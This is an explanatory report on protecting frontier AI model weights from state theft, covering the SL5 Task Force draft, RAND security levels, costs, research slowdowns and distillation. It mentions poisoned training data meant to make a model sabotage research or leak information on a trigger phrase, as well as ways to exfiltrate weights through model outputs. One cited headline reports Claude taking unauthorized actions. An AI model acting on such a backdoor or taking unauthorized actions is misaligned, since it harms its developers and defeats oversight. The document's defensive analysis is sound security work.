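The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, wants American developers to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. It is working out what they would have to prepare in advance, but it isn't asking them to switch now. The task force also thinks that, on their present course, developers will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

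Thiergart and colleagues wrote the task force's draft standard with help from a technical group of about 100 people, including security engineers from leading developers. They thank the head of security at OpenAI and the deputy head at Anthropic, though neither necessarily endorses the text. The draft aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. It has 43 controls in ten families, and nearly half of them are in two families, communications protection and supply chain risk. The draft builds on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) general catalogue of security controls, so a company that already uses the catalogue can see what SL5 would add.

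The draft covers only measures with long lead times, so a company that implemented all 43 controls would still need most of the controls the US government already applies to secret systems. Thiergart and colleagues start with the slow measures because spending more money later cannot speed them up much. Builders have to put shielding into a wall during construction, and chip makers settle a chip's security features before producing it.

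The benchmarks that RAND (2024) drew up for SL4 and SL5 cover more ground, from passwords to bodyguards, but in less detail.

| | RAND's SL4 | RAND's SL5 | Draft SL5 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Guards and electronic checks on every route to the weights; simple measures against eavesdropping | Armed guards; protection equivalent to that for top-secret material | Shielded, soundproof rooms built to US intelligence rules |
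| Hardware | Code audits for all hardware | Very few suppliers; mathematical proofs that key parts work correctly | Chips with security features agreed at the design stage |
| Staff | Reliability checks like those for US nuclear weapons personnel | Nobody works alone; bodyguards for key people | Five levels of vetting; two authorised people always present |
| Network | Weights on separate machines with a few managed connections | Complete isolation, or sealed devices that never release the weights | An isolated research network with smaller isolated areas inside it for weights |
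| Outgoing data | Hardware limit of about 5 percent of the weights' size a year | 50 gigabytes a month from an isolated network | Hardware limit; the developer sets the number |
| Weights in use | Confidential computing, when available | Sealed, tamperproof devices for serving models | Chips that keep out the computer they are plugged into |
| Testing | Outside attackers with experience of foreign intelligence services | A dedicated team searching for zero-days | Regular attempts to get data out; the developer sets how often |

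### Sites and buildings

At SL3, RAND asks for at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints between public areas and the servers, and frequent sweeps for intruders. These measures should stop a burglar, but a state may not need to enter the building. Computers give off faint radio signals, and their power use varies with what they are doing. A well-equipped attacker nearby can sometimes recover data from either.

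At SL4, RAND asks for protection against only the simplest of these attacks, but this still requires a separate room for the developer's machines. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet its conditions for storing weights. The much stricter draft SL5 standard requires every machine with a network path to protected weights to be in a "Red Zone", an area with continuous walls, floor and ceiling, radio shielding, filtered power and no windows unless safety codes require them. Racks that process the weights need an additional 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion. Ordinary data centres have few of these protections. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that current standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on such signals outside classified sites.

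One facility control bans wireless, audio and video equipment from Red Zones. A researcher entering one leaves her phone and headphones outside, passes through a pair of interlocking doors and works at a wired computer. She cannot join a video call from her desk, and because the network is isolated, she has to leave the room to look something up online. The ban protects against a hacked phone that records conversations or relays data. SL3 relies mainly on roughly monthly sweeps for unauthorised devices, which could easily miss a phone that its owner takes home every evening.

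The draft lets engineers work from offices in places such as San Francisco, connected to the isolated network by encrypted links, instead of moving to a remote data centre. Thiergart has warned that few engineers would agree to live in the desert. The offices would have to meet the same building rules as the data centres, so a company would have to rebuild part of its headquarters too.

Under the draft, the company's own security chief or site security manager certifies the building. The draft rightly lists this as an open question, since a company that has spent heavily on a building has an interest in approving it.

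### Chips and suppliers

SL3 calls for reputable suppliers, but a state can tamper with their products. A back door built into a chip during manufacturing can bypass every defence added later. RAND's SL4 therefore requires audits of the code on all hardware. In 2024, RAND called network cards and AI chips a particularly large gap. At SL5, a developer would make its own hardware or buy it from a few suppliers recommended by experts such as the national security community.

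Thiergart and colleagues want developers to require security features in their chip contracts. Each chip should have its own unforgeable identity, encrypt what it sends to other chips, run only signed code and detect tampering. It should also be able to hide its memory from the host, the ordinary computer that controls it. Buyers have to ask for these features while the manufacturer is still designing the chip, because once it is on sale they can only accept it as it is or choose another.

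Current chips don't meet these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a secure area in the host's processor to isolate memory, and commercial security designs of this kind don't cover physical attacks. That is a serious omission when defending against a state, which may find it easier to bribe a technician than to break the encryption.

Thiergart has also said there is no time to bring the whole supply chain to the United States, so other controls have to make up for parts the developer cannot fully trust. The sample inspections the draft requires will catch many counterfeits but could well miss a subtle change to a few chips.

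The draft treats training data as another supply that a state could contaminate. A poisoned document might teach a model to sabotage research or leak information when a certain phrase appears. Developers must therefore keep outside data in a separate area until it passes automated screening, and people must review whatever the screening flags. According to the draft, though, the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

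### Vetted staff

SL3 includes background checks and a programme for spotting insider threats, which should catch many employees who act alone. But a foreign intelligence service can give a recruit a convincing false history, or threaten the family of an employee with a clean record. At SL4, RAND therefore recommends closer monitoring, with help from counterintelligence agencies if possible.

The draft SL5 standard sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a questionnaire modelled on the one for US security clearances, and for the top two levels the company also interviews the applicant and referees. Staff at the third level and above must report foreign contacts, and those at the fourth and fifth must also tell the company about travel. The fifth level, for custodians of the weights, also restricts where people may work after they leave.

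The draft calls for surprisingly infrequent formal rescreening, every 13 months for custodians and every 18 months for the lowest level. Even at SL3, RAND recommends extensive screening every six months for people with access to weights. The draft adds continuous monitoring between screenings, which may matter more, but it leaves open how much monitoring privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois would allow.

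A company also cannot search intelligence files for an applicant's foreign connections, so Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be enough. Thiergart considers government clearances too slow for the AI industry. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports, however, that a US presidential memorandum of June 2026 lists personnel vetting among the ways agencies could support AI companies.

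Researchers would notice the two-person rule more than any other staff control. Only custodians, the top level of staff, may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and even staff at the fourth level need a custodian with them throughout. Two authorised people must be present at all times, so a researcher could not go in alone at night to fix a failed training run. The rule makes it much harder for one recruited employee to plant a device or copy data, although a state could still recruit two employees.

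The draft's rule that every terminal on the isolated network must be in a Red Zone doesn't seem workable yet, because a company with hundreds of researchers would need either hundreds of custodians or a great many escorts. But RAND allows only 50 people direct access to weights on an isolated network even at SL3, and some of its experts wanted far fewer. Relaxing the escort rule for offices that have no direct access to weights could solve this.

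### Isolated networks

SL3 allows weights to be stored on a network with a route to the internet if people can reach them only through restricted software. An attacker with enough zero-days can break into an employee's laptop, then the servers, then the restricted software. Isolating the network removes that route and forces the attacker to get a person or a device inside, as with Stuxnet.

RAND requires complete isolation only for the weights. Thiergart and colleagues would isolate the whole research network and put the weights in "Weight Enclaves", smaller areas inside it with tighter controls. Training, fine-tuning and anything else that needs direct access to the weights happens in an enclave, which runs only code that has passed tests and been digitally signed. Nobody may write and run code there interactively. Researchers and AI models doing research can experiment more freely on the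 rest of the network, but they must wait for approval before running new code on the weights.

Each enclave has to fit in one building and may not connect directly to another enclave. Large transfers go by encrypted drive. These rules are a problem for a developer that trains one model across several sites, because the sites normally exchange updates throughout the run. The draft suggests that the sites could exchange updates once a day by courier, but acknowledges that such training may prove infeasible. It leaves open whether long-distance links can ever be safe enough against states, even with two encryption devices from different manufacturers in series.

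Some of the preparation would not disrupt researchers' work. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a short post for heads of security, suggests laying extra network cables now and leaving them unused, or recording which websites employees need, with their consent. Work like this probably determines whether switching takes six months or three years. According to MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, the SL5 team is now building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading developers.

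### Limits on outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data is meant to work even after every other defense has failed. At SL3, limits apply to only some of the ways to reach the weights, and an intruder may be able to switch them off. At SL4, the limit covers every connection and is enforced physically, for example by a cable that cannot carry more data than the limit allows.

For SL4, RAND suggests that the data able to leave in a year should total no more than about 5 percent of the weights' size. For a ten-terabyte model, that is 500 gigabytes a year, or about 16 kilobytes per second, and a thief using the whole limit would need 20 years to take all the weights. The limit in *AI 2040*, one megabyte per second, is about 60 times looser. RAND's SL5 limit is 50 gigabytes a month, or 600 gigabytes a year, slightly more than SL4 allows for a model of this size. But the SL5 limit also counts data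 carried out on drives and paper, and SL5 includes everything in SL4, so the stricter limit applies.

The theft would take less than 20 years if the thief doesn't need all ten terabytes. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of the weights is at most a tenth the size of the file, which would cut the time to two years or less. Brown, Rivera and colleagues found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) that weights may shrink even further, so a safe limit needs a wide margin.

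RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Both could be right about different systems, since 16 kilobytes per second is enough for a research enclave that sends out short results but too little for a popular chatbot.

### Weights in use

SL3 protects weights mainly by controlling who and what can access them. Encryption can protect the weights in storage, but a chip has to decrypt them to compute with them, and someone who controls the host may then be able to read them. Confidential computing prevents this by decrypting the weights only in a protected area that the host cannot read. It also lets outsiders verify which code is running there.

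Under RAND's SL4 conditions, the key never leaves the protected area, only audited code runs inside, and only the model's answers come out. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, although in 2024 the technology for AI chips was not ready for production.

A white paper by Anthropic and the security company Irregular describes two designs, one in which the AI chip has its own protected area and one in which a protected area in the host's main processor extends to the chip. The draft SL5 standard accepts only chips that can shut out the host by themselves. This leaves one less component to trust but rules out much of today's hardware.

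An attacker might also be able to combine several harmless, approved operations into one that leaks data. The draft mentions two possible remedies: checking that operations run in an approved order, and merging them into larger blocks that engineers have verified as a whole. It leaves open whether either will work for training and research.

RAND proposed serving models at SL5 from sealed devices like those that protect the internet's most sensitive encryption keys. The weights are loaded once, and then the device only answers requests or allows limited fine-tuning. RAND knew of no such device for AI models in 2024, and *AI Security Priorities* still treated such hardware as a research goal in July 2026.

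### Attacks by hired experts

Outside testing takes the least time to arrange, so it comes last, but nothing else is as good at finding forgotten connections. RAND's SL3 already includes a well-funded outside team with access to the company's code and employee credentials, but that team may lack experience of how intelligence services work. At SL4 the testers need a track record of dealing with capable foreign services, and they attack the buildings as well as the software. Software inside the protected area constantly tries to contact the internet to reveal any hole in the isolation. A team also starts from the server that holds the weights and looks for ways to get data out.

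The company also needs people who can fix what the testers find. Under RAND's SL4, the security team would have about 100 members, at least ten of them with direct experience of state-level hacking. The SL3 minimum is two dozen people or 5 percent of all staff, whichever is larger.

Testers and auditors have few official standards to use. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which drew on input from 21 security experts, found no official standards written specifically for AI data centres. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), still a draft, offers only basic recommendations. The agenda for a July workshop at NIST (2026) lists talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3. For now, a developer that says it has reached SL4 is largely relying on its own interpretation of RAND's list.

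### Models with millions of customers

A developer can keep a research model in a closed building and let out only short results, but a model with customers has to send out every answer. If a million people each receive ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes, the total is 11 terabytes a year, slightly more than the size of a ten-terabyte model. RAND's SL4 limit of 500 gigabytes would be enough for about 45,000 such customers, and far fewer if they wanted images or speech. Spreading the service over many sites doesn't solve the problem, because a thief inside all of them could take a different piece of the weights from each.

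RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers. In 2025, Thiergart listed whether a developer could serve a model at SL5 as an open question.

A developer could also check its model's answers for hidden data. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) have a separate, trusted server recompute the answers with the same random numbers and flag words the model would have been very unlikely to choose. On an open model with 30 billion weights, this left a thief less than 0.5% of the outgoing text to hide data in. They estimate that with this check, stealing a one-terabyte model unnoticed from a busy service would take more than 200 days instead of about one, and they see the check as a step from SL3 to SL4.

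The time needed to steal a model still depends on the size of the service. At half a percent, answers to a million customers could leak a ten-terabyte model in about 180 years, while answers to a hundred million could leak it in less than two. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) improves the method so that a developer can check after every answer without accumulating false alarms. Some very slow leaks still went undetected for 250 answers. Such leaks may be too slow to steal weights in bulk, but they could be enough to steal a small secret such as an encryption key.

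The more promising approach is to keep different models in different environments. A developer could keep its best research model at an isolated site and use ordinary data centres to serve the public an older or weaker model, whose theft would matter less. Thiergart and colleagues expect that as AI automates research, more of the best models' value will come from research inside the company and less from customers, which should make this approach more attractive.

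RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) adds a third environment, an SL5 site that runs finished models for national security and emergency services. The site uses links that physically carry data in only one direction, and engineers prove mathematically that its most critical parts work as intended. RAND says developers could build such sites today with proven technology, a big change from its assessment of SL5 two years earlier. But connections are limited, the software is fixed and few people may enter, so the design suits neither a mass-market chatbot nor a research group that changes its code every day.

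Separate environments do little to protect a model that its developer also sells through ordinary clouds, as with Claude Gov. A developer relying on this approach would have to hold back any model that needs SL5, perhaps for a long time and while competitors sell theirs.

### Can anyone reach SL5?

In an online discussion, one participant argued that developers would need SL5 by the time AI speeds up AI research tenfold. The participant said that even one of China's three highest-priority cyber operations of the year should have an 80 to 90 percent chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. Another participant, who had worked in formal security, replied that no known measures could achieve this for a file in daily use.

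Part of the disagreement was about the meaning of "top priority". The sceptic first took it to mean something as important to China as the survival of the state, which is far more than RAND's definition of SL5 requires. After this was cleared up, the sceptic still thought that RAND had left out a number of standard spying techniques, and that even perfect enforcement of the rules wouldn't help if the rules missed something.

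The sceptic also expected companies to refuse isolation and strict supplier rules, adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. That prediction about companies' behaviour doesn't show that SL5 is impossible. Anthropic's record in 2026 partly fits the prediction. The company doubted isolated networks in May and was testing a prototype by October, but it postponed the physical security that was supposed to go with them.

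Tests probably cannot settle the matter. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in five attacks would succeed, a developer would have to withstand 14 realistic, independent attacks in a row, or 29 to be as confident that fewer than one in ten would. A realistic attack at this level could involve 1,000 people and a billion dollars, and nobody will pay for 14 of those. The 80 to 90 percent figure will therefore remain a matter of judgement, as will the claim that nobody can reach it.

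An 80 percent chance of holding out for two years looks too optimistic for a whole AI company as it works today, with a large staff and software that changes every day, so the sceptic has the better case there. That chance seems much more plausible for a small site with fixed software, few staff and sealed hardware, along the lines of RAND's 2026 design, although there is no public record of anyone building one and letting experts attack it. The target is also less reassuring if several states try to steal the weights. If three states each make one independent attempt with a 10 to 20 percent chance of success, the chance that all three fail is only 51 to 73 percent.

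The sceptic would rather developers prepared for the consequences of theft. They should prepare anyway, but that is a poor reason to give up on preventing theft. A defence that falls well short of 80 percent would still help if it forced a state to use one of its few top-priority operations on each developer it wanted to steal from.

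## What stronger security would cost in money, time and research speed

No one seems to have published a total price for SL4, and no developer has published a measurement of how much SL4 or SL5 would slow its research. The available estimates suggest that the leading developers could afford the expense. They would find slower research harder to accept.

Stronger security requires money for buildings, hardware and staff. It also takes time, because a developer that decides to reach a given security level must wait until the protection works. After that, research slows as researchers wait for approvals and do without their usual tools. Spending more shortens the initial wait only slightly, so an early start matters more than a larger budget.

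| Cost | Level | Estimate | Author and basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | SL4 | None known | |
| Money | SL5 | Tens of billions of dollars for full-scale sites | Nevo, in a proposal for IFP; no breakdown |
| Money | SL5 | About a third of an AI company's budget | A former member of Anthropic's security team; a guess in a 2024 talk |
| Time | SL4 | None known | |
| Time | SL5 | About five years for the missing technology | RAND, 2024; expert interviews |
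| Time | SL5 | Two to three years | Nevo, for IFP; length of a proposed national programme |
| Time | SL5, weights only | About 12 months from SL3 | Dean; forecast that assumes a top-priority government effort |
| Time | SL5 | Ready to switch on by 2028 or 2029, then up to six months | Thiergart and colleagues; a target |
| Time | Isolated networks | Probably more than one to two years | Anthropic, May 2026; early internal discussions |
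| Research speed | SL4 and SL5 | No figure known | |

### Money

Nevo's tens of billions would pay for complete data centres, which the US government would own and run with private partners. A company would have to buy much of this anyway, including power and cooling, so the extra cost of security is smaller than the total. There appears to be no public comparison of the same data centre with and without SL5 protection, which makes that extra cost hard to estimate. Nevo would start with small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train them. These should be far cheaper, though he gives no price.

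The former Anthropic employee warned that the guess of a third was not well calibrated. If security takes a third of the total budget, it adds half to everything else the company spends. Adding half to the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024 would mean another $2.5 billion a year. The share is probably lower now that the companies are much bigger, because a security team or a code audit does not become ten times as expensive when the model it protects costs ten times as much to train. Spending on shielded racks and secure chips does rise with computing power, so the share would not fall in proportion to the company's growth.

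RAND's benchmark for SL4 calls for a security team of about 100 people. Assuming each costs the company $1 million a year, the team would cost $100 million a year. That excludes the cost of buildings, hardware audits and limits on outgoing data. Even if these raised the total tenfold, SL4 would cost about $1 billion a year.

AI companies rarely publish what a training run costs, so any comparison with 2026 spending is rough. OpenAI's final training runs cost about $500 million in 2024. If that spending grew 3.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for training costs, it would reach about $6 billion in 2026. The SL4 cost above would then be about a sixth of OpenAI's spending on final runs, and a much smaller share of its whole research budget.

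SL5 is a bigger commitment, but the largest companies could afford it. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, as Ortutay reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A $20 billion site would take about a quarter of that, and a $50 billion site more than 60%. The company also needs the money for chips and staff, but a secure data centre could provide some of the computing power it was already going to buy.

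A $20 billion site would also cost 20 times as much as the most expensive operation that RAND expects SL5 to stop. But the site would have to withstand many operations over its lifetime, and its owner could use it for research the whole time.

### Calendar time

Estimates of how long SL5 would take range from one year to five, largely because they measure different periods. RAND's five-year estimate covers developing technology that did not exist in 2024. Thiergart and colleagues separate the years of preparation from the final switch.

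Dean's forecast of 12 months is for a weaker standard than RAND's SL5. He counts a developer as having reached the top level for weights if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping a top-priority attempt to steal them in under two months. RAND's attacker can keep trying for several years. Dean also polled security professionals anonymously at workshops, and they tended to think SL5 would take more than six months and a top-priority government effort. That result is consistent with his forecast, but equally consistent with a forecast of five years.

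A year also looks too short to get chips with the right security features, because buyers have to request those features years ahead. A developer starting from nothing could perhaps isolate and guard a site within 12 months, but it would have to use chips that trust the computers they are plugged into. Two to three years seems more realistic for a serious effort that begins now, and only if chip makers cooperate early.

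Thiergart told an audience in May 2025 that the work needed to happen within one to two years and was probably about three years late. More optimistically, Nevo argues that building the tools for SL5 does not in itself slow AI progress, because nobody has to use them until the need arises.

He is probably right about buildings and cables, but the preparation also needs security engineers, who are scarce. Anthropic postponed its isolated-network project in May 2026 to prioritize ordinary hardening. A company that is still fixing everyday weaknesses will fix them more slowly if it also prepares for the long term.

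### Research speed

Thiergart has said that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret US programmes, where people see only the information they need for their own task, would bring "prohibitive productivity costs" to AI companies. This is a serious problem in AI research, where hearing about one team's failed experiment can save another team a month. Thiergart did not estimate the lost productivity, and the restrictions she objected to go further than SL5 requires. The task force she helps to lead is trying to design something less disruptive.

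In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Nevo said he expects the SL5 rules to affect only small groups, because most work at an AI company does not require direct access to the full weights of its best model. Dean assumed that at the end of 2024 about 1,000 employees of a leading company could interact with weights in their daily research. The two views are compatible, because a researcher who runs experiments on a model every day may never need to read or copy its weights.

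How much research capacity a company loses depends heavily on where it draws the boundary for strict security rules. In a hypothetical company with 1,000 researchers, rules that cover 50 of them and halve their speed would reduce research capacity by 2.5 percent. Isolating the whole research network and slowing everyone by a quarter would reduce it by 25 percent. The draft SL5 standard draws the wider boundary, with looser rules away from the weights. Nevo's narrower boundary could still reduce capacity by much more than 2.5 percent if the 50 people run the main training jobs and everyone else has to wait for them.

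AI tools could increase or reduce the amount that strong security slows research. One online commenter expects isolated networks to hurt productivity more as AI tools improve, since people on them can't use tools hosted elsewhere, but says AI companies may be an exception because they can run their own models inside the network. That seems right, provided the isolated site has enough chips for both the models and the experiments. As models take over more of the research, fewer people will need to enter the site, so restrictions on staff should slow research less.

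A company could also lose researchers. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. A standard government background check can take months or even years, and by one measure nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China. Protecting a developer's know-how as strictly as its weights would affect still more people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list limits on remote work, travel and communication among the measures this could require.

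### Anthropic's test of work on an isolated network

Anthropic has come closest to measuring how much stronger security would reduce productivity. It designed a mock research environment partly to find out "what the productivity impact would be" if its key workflows ran under extreme security. The design included limited remote connections that Anthropic called "green lines".

In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but it did not explain whether the obstacle was hardware, staff or lost productivity. It kept the project going to get "a more confident and grounded view".

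By October, Anthropic had put most of its effort on the project into running workloads in prototype environments to find out how much those environments would reduce productivity. It had also looked at the systems that would take longest to change.

Anthropic's public update on the results gives no productivity figure and omits the cost and time estimates the company had planned, so outsiders cannot tell whether isolation would slow the company by 5 percent or by half. The update also does not withdraw the doubt from May. Running a finished model on an isolated network is easier than doing research on one, because the software changes less often and fewer people need access. The company could therefore run a finished model on an isolated network soon, as it plans to, and still consider isolated research years away.

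A published figure would probably have been too low anyway. Anthropic did not concentrate on the physical controls, which cause much of the inconvenience to people. Running a workload on an isolated cluster can show how much longer a training job takes, but not how much time researchers lose to escorts and device bans. Long queues are also unlikely to show up in a very small environment. Ten people may get their code approved within an hour, while 500 people sending code to the same reviewers could wait days.

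Even an incomplete measurement would be better than the guesses people rely on now. Anthropic has good reasons to keep its inventory of controls private, but a rough estimate of how much the controls slow research, such as 10 to 20 percent, would be of little use to a thief and would help other developers decide whether to try the same thing. Anyone assessing Anthropic's plan should ask for that estimate first.

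### What Anthropic has been willing to pay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the next generation of models required better alignment and security than the company had. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will wait longer if necessary.

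The company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). Dozens had already moved in the preceding months. Earlier in the year, the company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams while product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). At an assumed $1 million per person per year, the 100 people cost $100 million a year, the same as RAND's whole SL4 security team. But many of them will work on alignment or misuse, which doesn't protect model weights from theft.

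Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and between a ninth and a quarter of a lead of six to twelve months.

The AI Futures Project thinks the real delay is much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the group's model gives a median delay in dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, which the group considers a slight underestimate. The main reason is that Anthropic has not stopped its other research. Amodei also expects smaller-scale work to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay, but he is referring to the schedule for a model, while Lifland is estimating when AI reaches a dangerous level of ability. A model can arrive weeks late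 with little effect on that date if the company keeps finding better methods in the meantime.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had sacrificed anything, since it might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be using its chips for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders cannot rule this out. Another commenter replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause announced so publicly. Moving 100 people off the company's most valuable work also makes a purely cosmetic delay less likely, since good publicity alone would not require it.

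Lifland expects a short delay on every new model to slow research more than a single conspicuous pause. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that improves later models. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later. Tight security controls also apply to every model, and on every working day, so even a modest daily restriction can slow research more than a single pause.

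Anthropic has accepted other losses. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment". Those delays gave the company time to improve its misuse filters and monitoring, so they are weaker evidence of what it would give up to prevent theft.

This evidence supports only the conclusion that Anthropic will give up some weeks and reassign hundreds of people without being legally required to. The six-week pause is about 11.5 percent of a year, similar to a year of mildly slower research, but if Lifland is right, it reduces a year's progress by less than 1 percent. Under either estimate, the pause is not evidence that the company would accept a slowdown of 15 or 40 percent for as long as a threat from states exists.

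### A break-even calculation

Stronger security helps a developer keep its lead only if it saves more lead time by preventing theft than it loses by slowing research. In an example with invented numbers, a developer is six months ahead of a foreign rival, and stronger security slows its research by 15 percent for 12 months, so it loses 1.8 months of progress. If theft would wipe out the whole six-month lead, the measures break even when they cut the probability of theft by 1.8/6, or 30 percentage points. If research slows by 40 percent, the developer loses 4.8 months and needs a cut of 80 points.

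If a slowdown *s* lasts *T* months and the lead is *L* months, the necessary cut is *sT*/*L*. The table applies this formula to 12 months of tighter security, with leads of six, eight and twelve months. Eight months is IFP's estimate of the American lead over China, and six and twelve are the ends of Amodei's range.

| Slowdown | Progress lost | Six-month lead | Eight-month lead | Twelve-month lead |
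|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 months | 10 points | 7.5 points | 5 points |
| 15% | 1.8 months | 30 points | 22.5 points | 15 points |
| 25% | 3 months | 50 points | 37.5 points | 25 points |
| 40% | 4.8 months | 80 points | 60 points | 40 points |

The size of the research slowdown matters most, because it strongly affects whether stronger security is worthwhile, and nobody outside the companies has a measurement of it. If the slowdown is 5 percent, almost any security measure that seriously hinders a state is worth having. With a 40 percent slowdown and a six-month lead, security would have to cut the risk of theft from at least 80 percent to nearly zero to be worthwhile, which no known set of controls can guarantee.

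The formula slightly overstates how much security must reduce the risk of theft to justify the delay. If a state steals the weights despite the new measures, the developer would have lost its lead anyway, so the 1.8 months it gave up make no difference. With a remaining probability of theft *q*, the necessary cut shrinks to (1 − *q*) × *sT*/*L*. A developer that still faced a 20 percent risk would need a cut of 24 percentage points instead of 30. With the 40 percent slowdown, it would still need a large cut, of 64 points instead of 80.

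How long the slowdown lasts is nearly as important, and a developer has more control over it. Suppose the developer prepares for SL5 in advance but works under the full rules only for the four months when theft would do the most damage. Even a 40 percent slowdown then delays its research by 1.6 months, and the necessary cut is about 27 points. This is the best argument for the SL5 Task Force's plan to prepare early and switch late. The danger is that a state steals the model before the switch, or that the developer notices too late that the critical months have begun.

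Theft may also erase less than the whole lead, since the thief has to run the model on its own chips. If the rival gains only three of the six months, security that slows research by 15 percent must cut the chance of theft by 60 percentage points to break even, and a 40 percent slowdown would always lose more lead than it saved. But the calculation leaves out every other harm from a stolen model, such as its use in weapons programmes or its release to the public. Someone who considers these harms as bad as losing another six months of lead would count a theft as a loss of twelve months, which lowers the threshold for a 15 percent slowdown to 15 points.

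It also treats slower research only as a loss. People who think AI is advancing too fast, as Amodei now does, may welcome some of the slowdown. But locked rooms and approval queues delay safety researchers too, so they are an inefficient way to gain time for safety work.

The same method applies to Anthropic's pause. If the pause delayed research by the full six weeks, or about 1.4 months, against a six-month lead, it would have to reduce the risk of theft by 23 percentage points to be justified by security alone. If the delay was two to three days, Lifland's figure, a reduction of one or two points would be enough. The pause may well achieve that even if the new defences stop only some state operations.

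The calculation changes most for a company with a close competitor at home. If another American developer is three months behind and doesn't tighten its own security, a 15 percent slowdown over a year would cut the more secure company's lead by 1.8 months. A 40 percent slowdown would leave it 1.8 months behind, whether or not any state had tried to steal from it. If both companies slow down equally, neither overtakes the other, and they lose ground only to foreign rivals.

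## What weight protection achieves when outputs and know-how also leak

Guarding weights achieves little if a rival can get the same abilities another way, such as by training its own model on the protected model's answers, learning how the developer built that model, or downloading an open-weight model that is nearly as good. These routes remove much of the value of protecting a model that is already on sale, but they matter much less for one that its developer uses only internally.

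### Training on a model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" on the answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an early case. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to train a model from Alibaba. Isolated networks and shielded rooms do not stop distillation, because it uses the answers that the teacher model's developer sells.

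How much a student model learns depends partly on how hard the task is. In an experiment in *The Distillation Game* (2026), a small open-weight model with about 3 billion weights was trained on worked solutions from three commercial models. Its score on a test of school maths rose from under 1 percent to between 52 and 55 percent. On a harder test, its score rose from 1 percent to between 12 and 16 percent, but training on final answers alone raised it to 11 percent. A larger student would probably have learned more, and the big Chinese developers have much larger models.

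In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They advised American developers to look for suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share their findings with each other.

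The advisory calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are weak evidence for it. Heavy use shows that a company finds the answers useful, but it doesn't show how much worse its models would be without them. Some of the dates also look wrong. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

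The scale itself is not in much doubt. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February and gives counts for five of them. The daily averages below are calculated from those counts.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
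| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba reached Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

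### How much distillation explains

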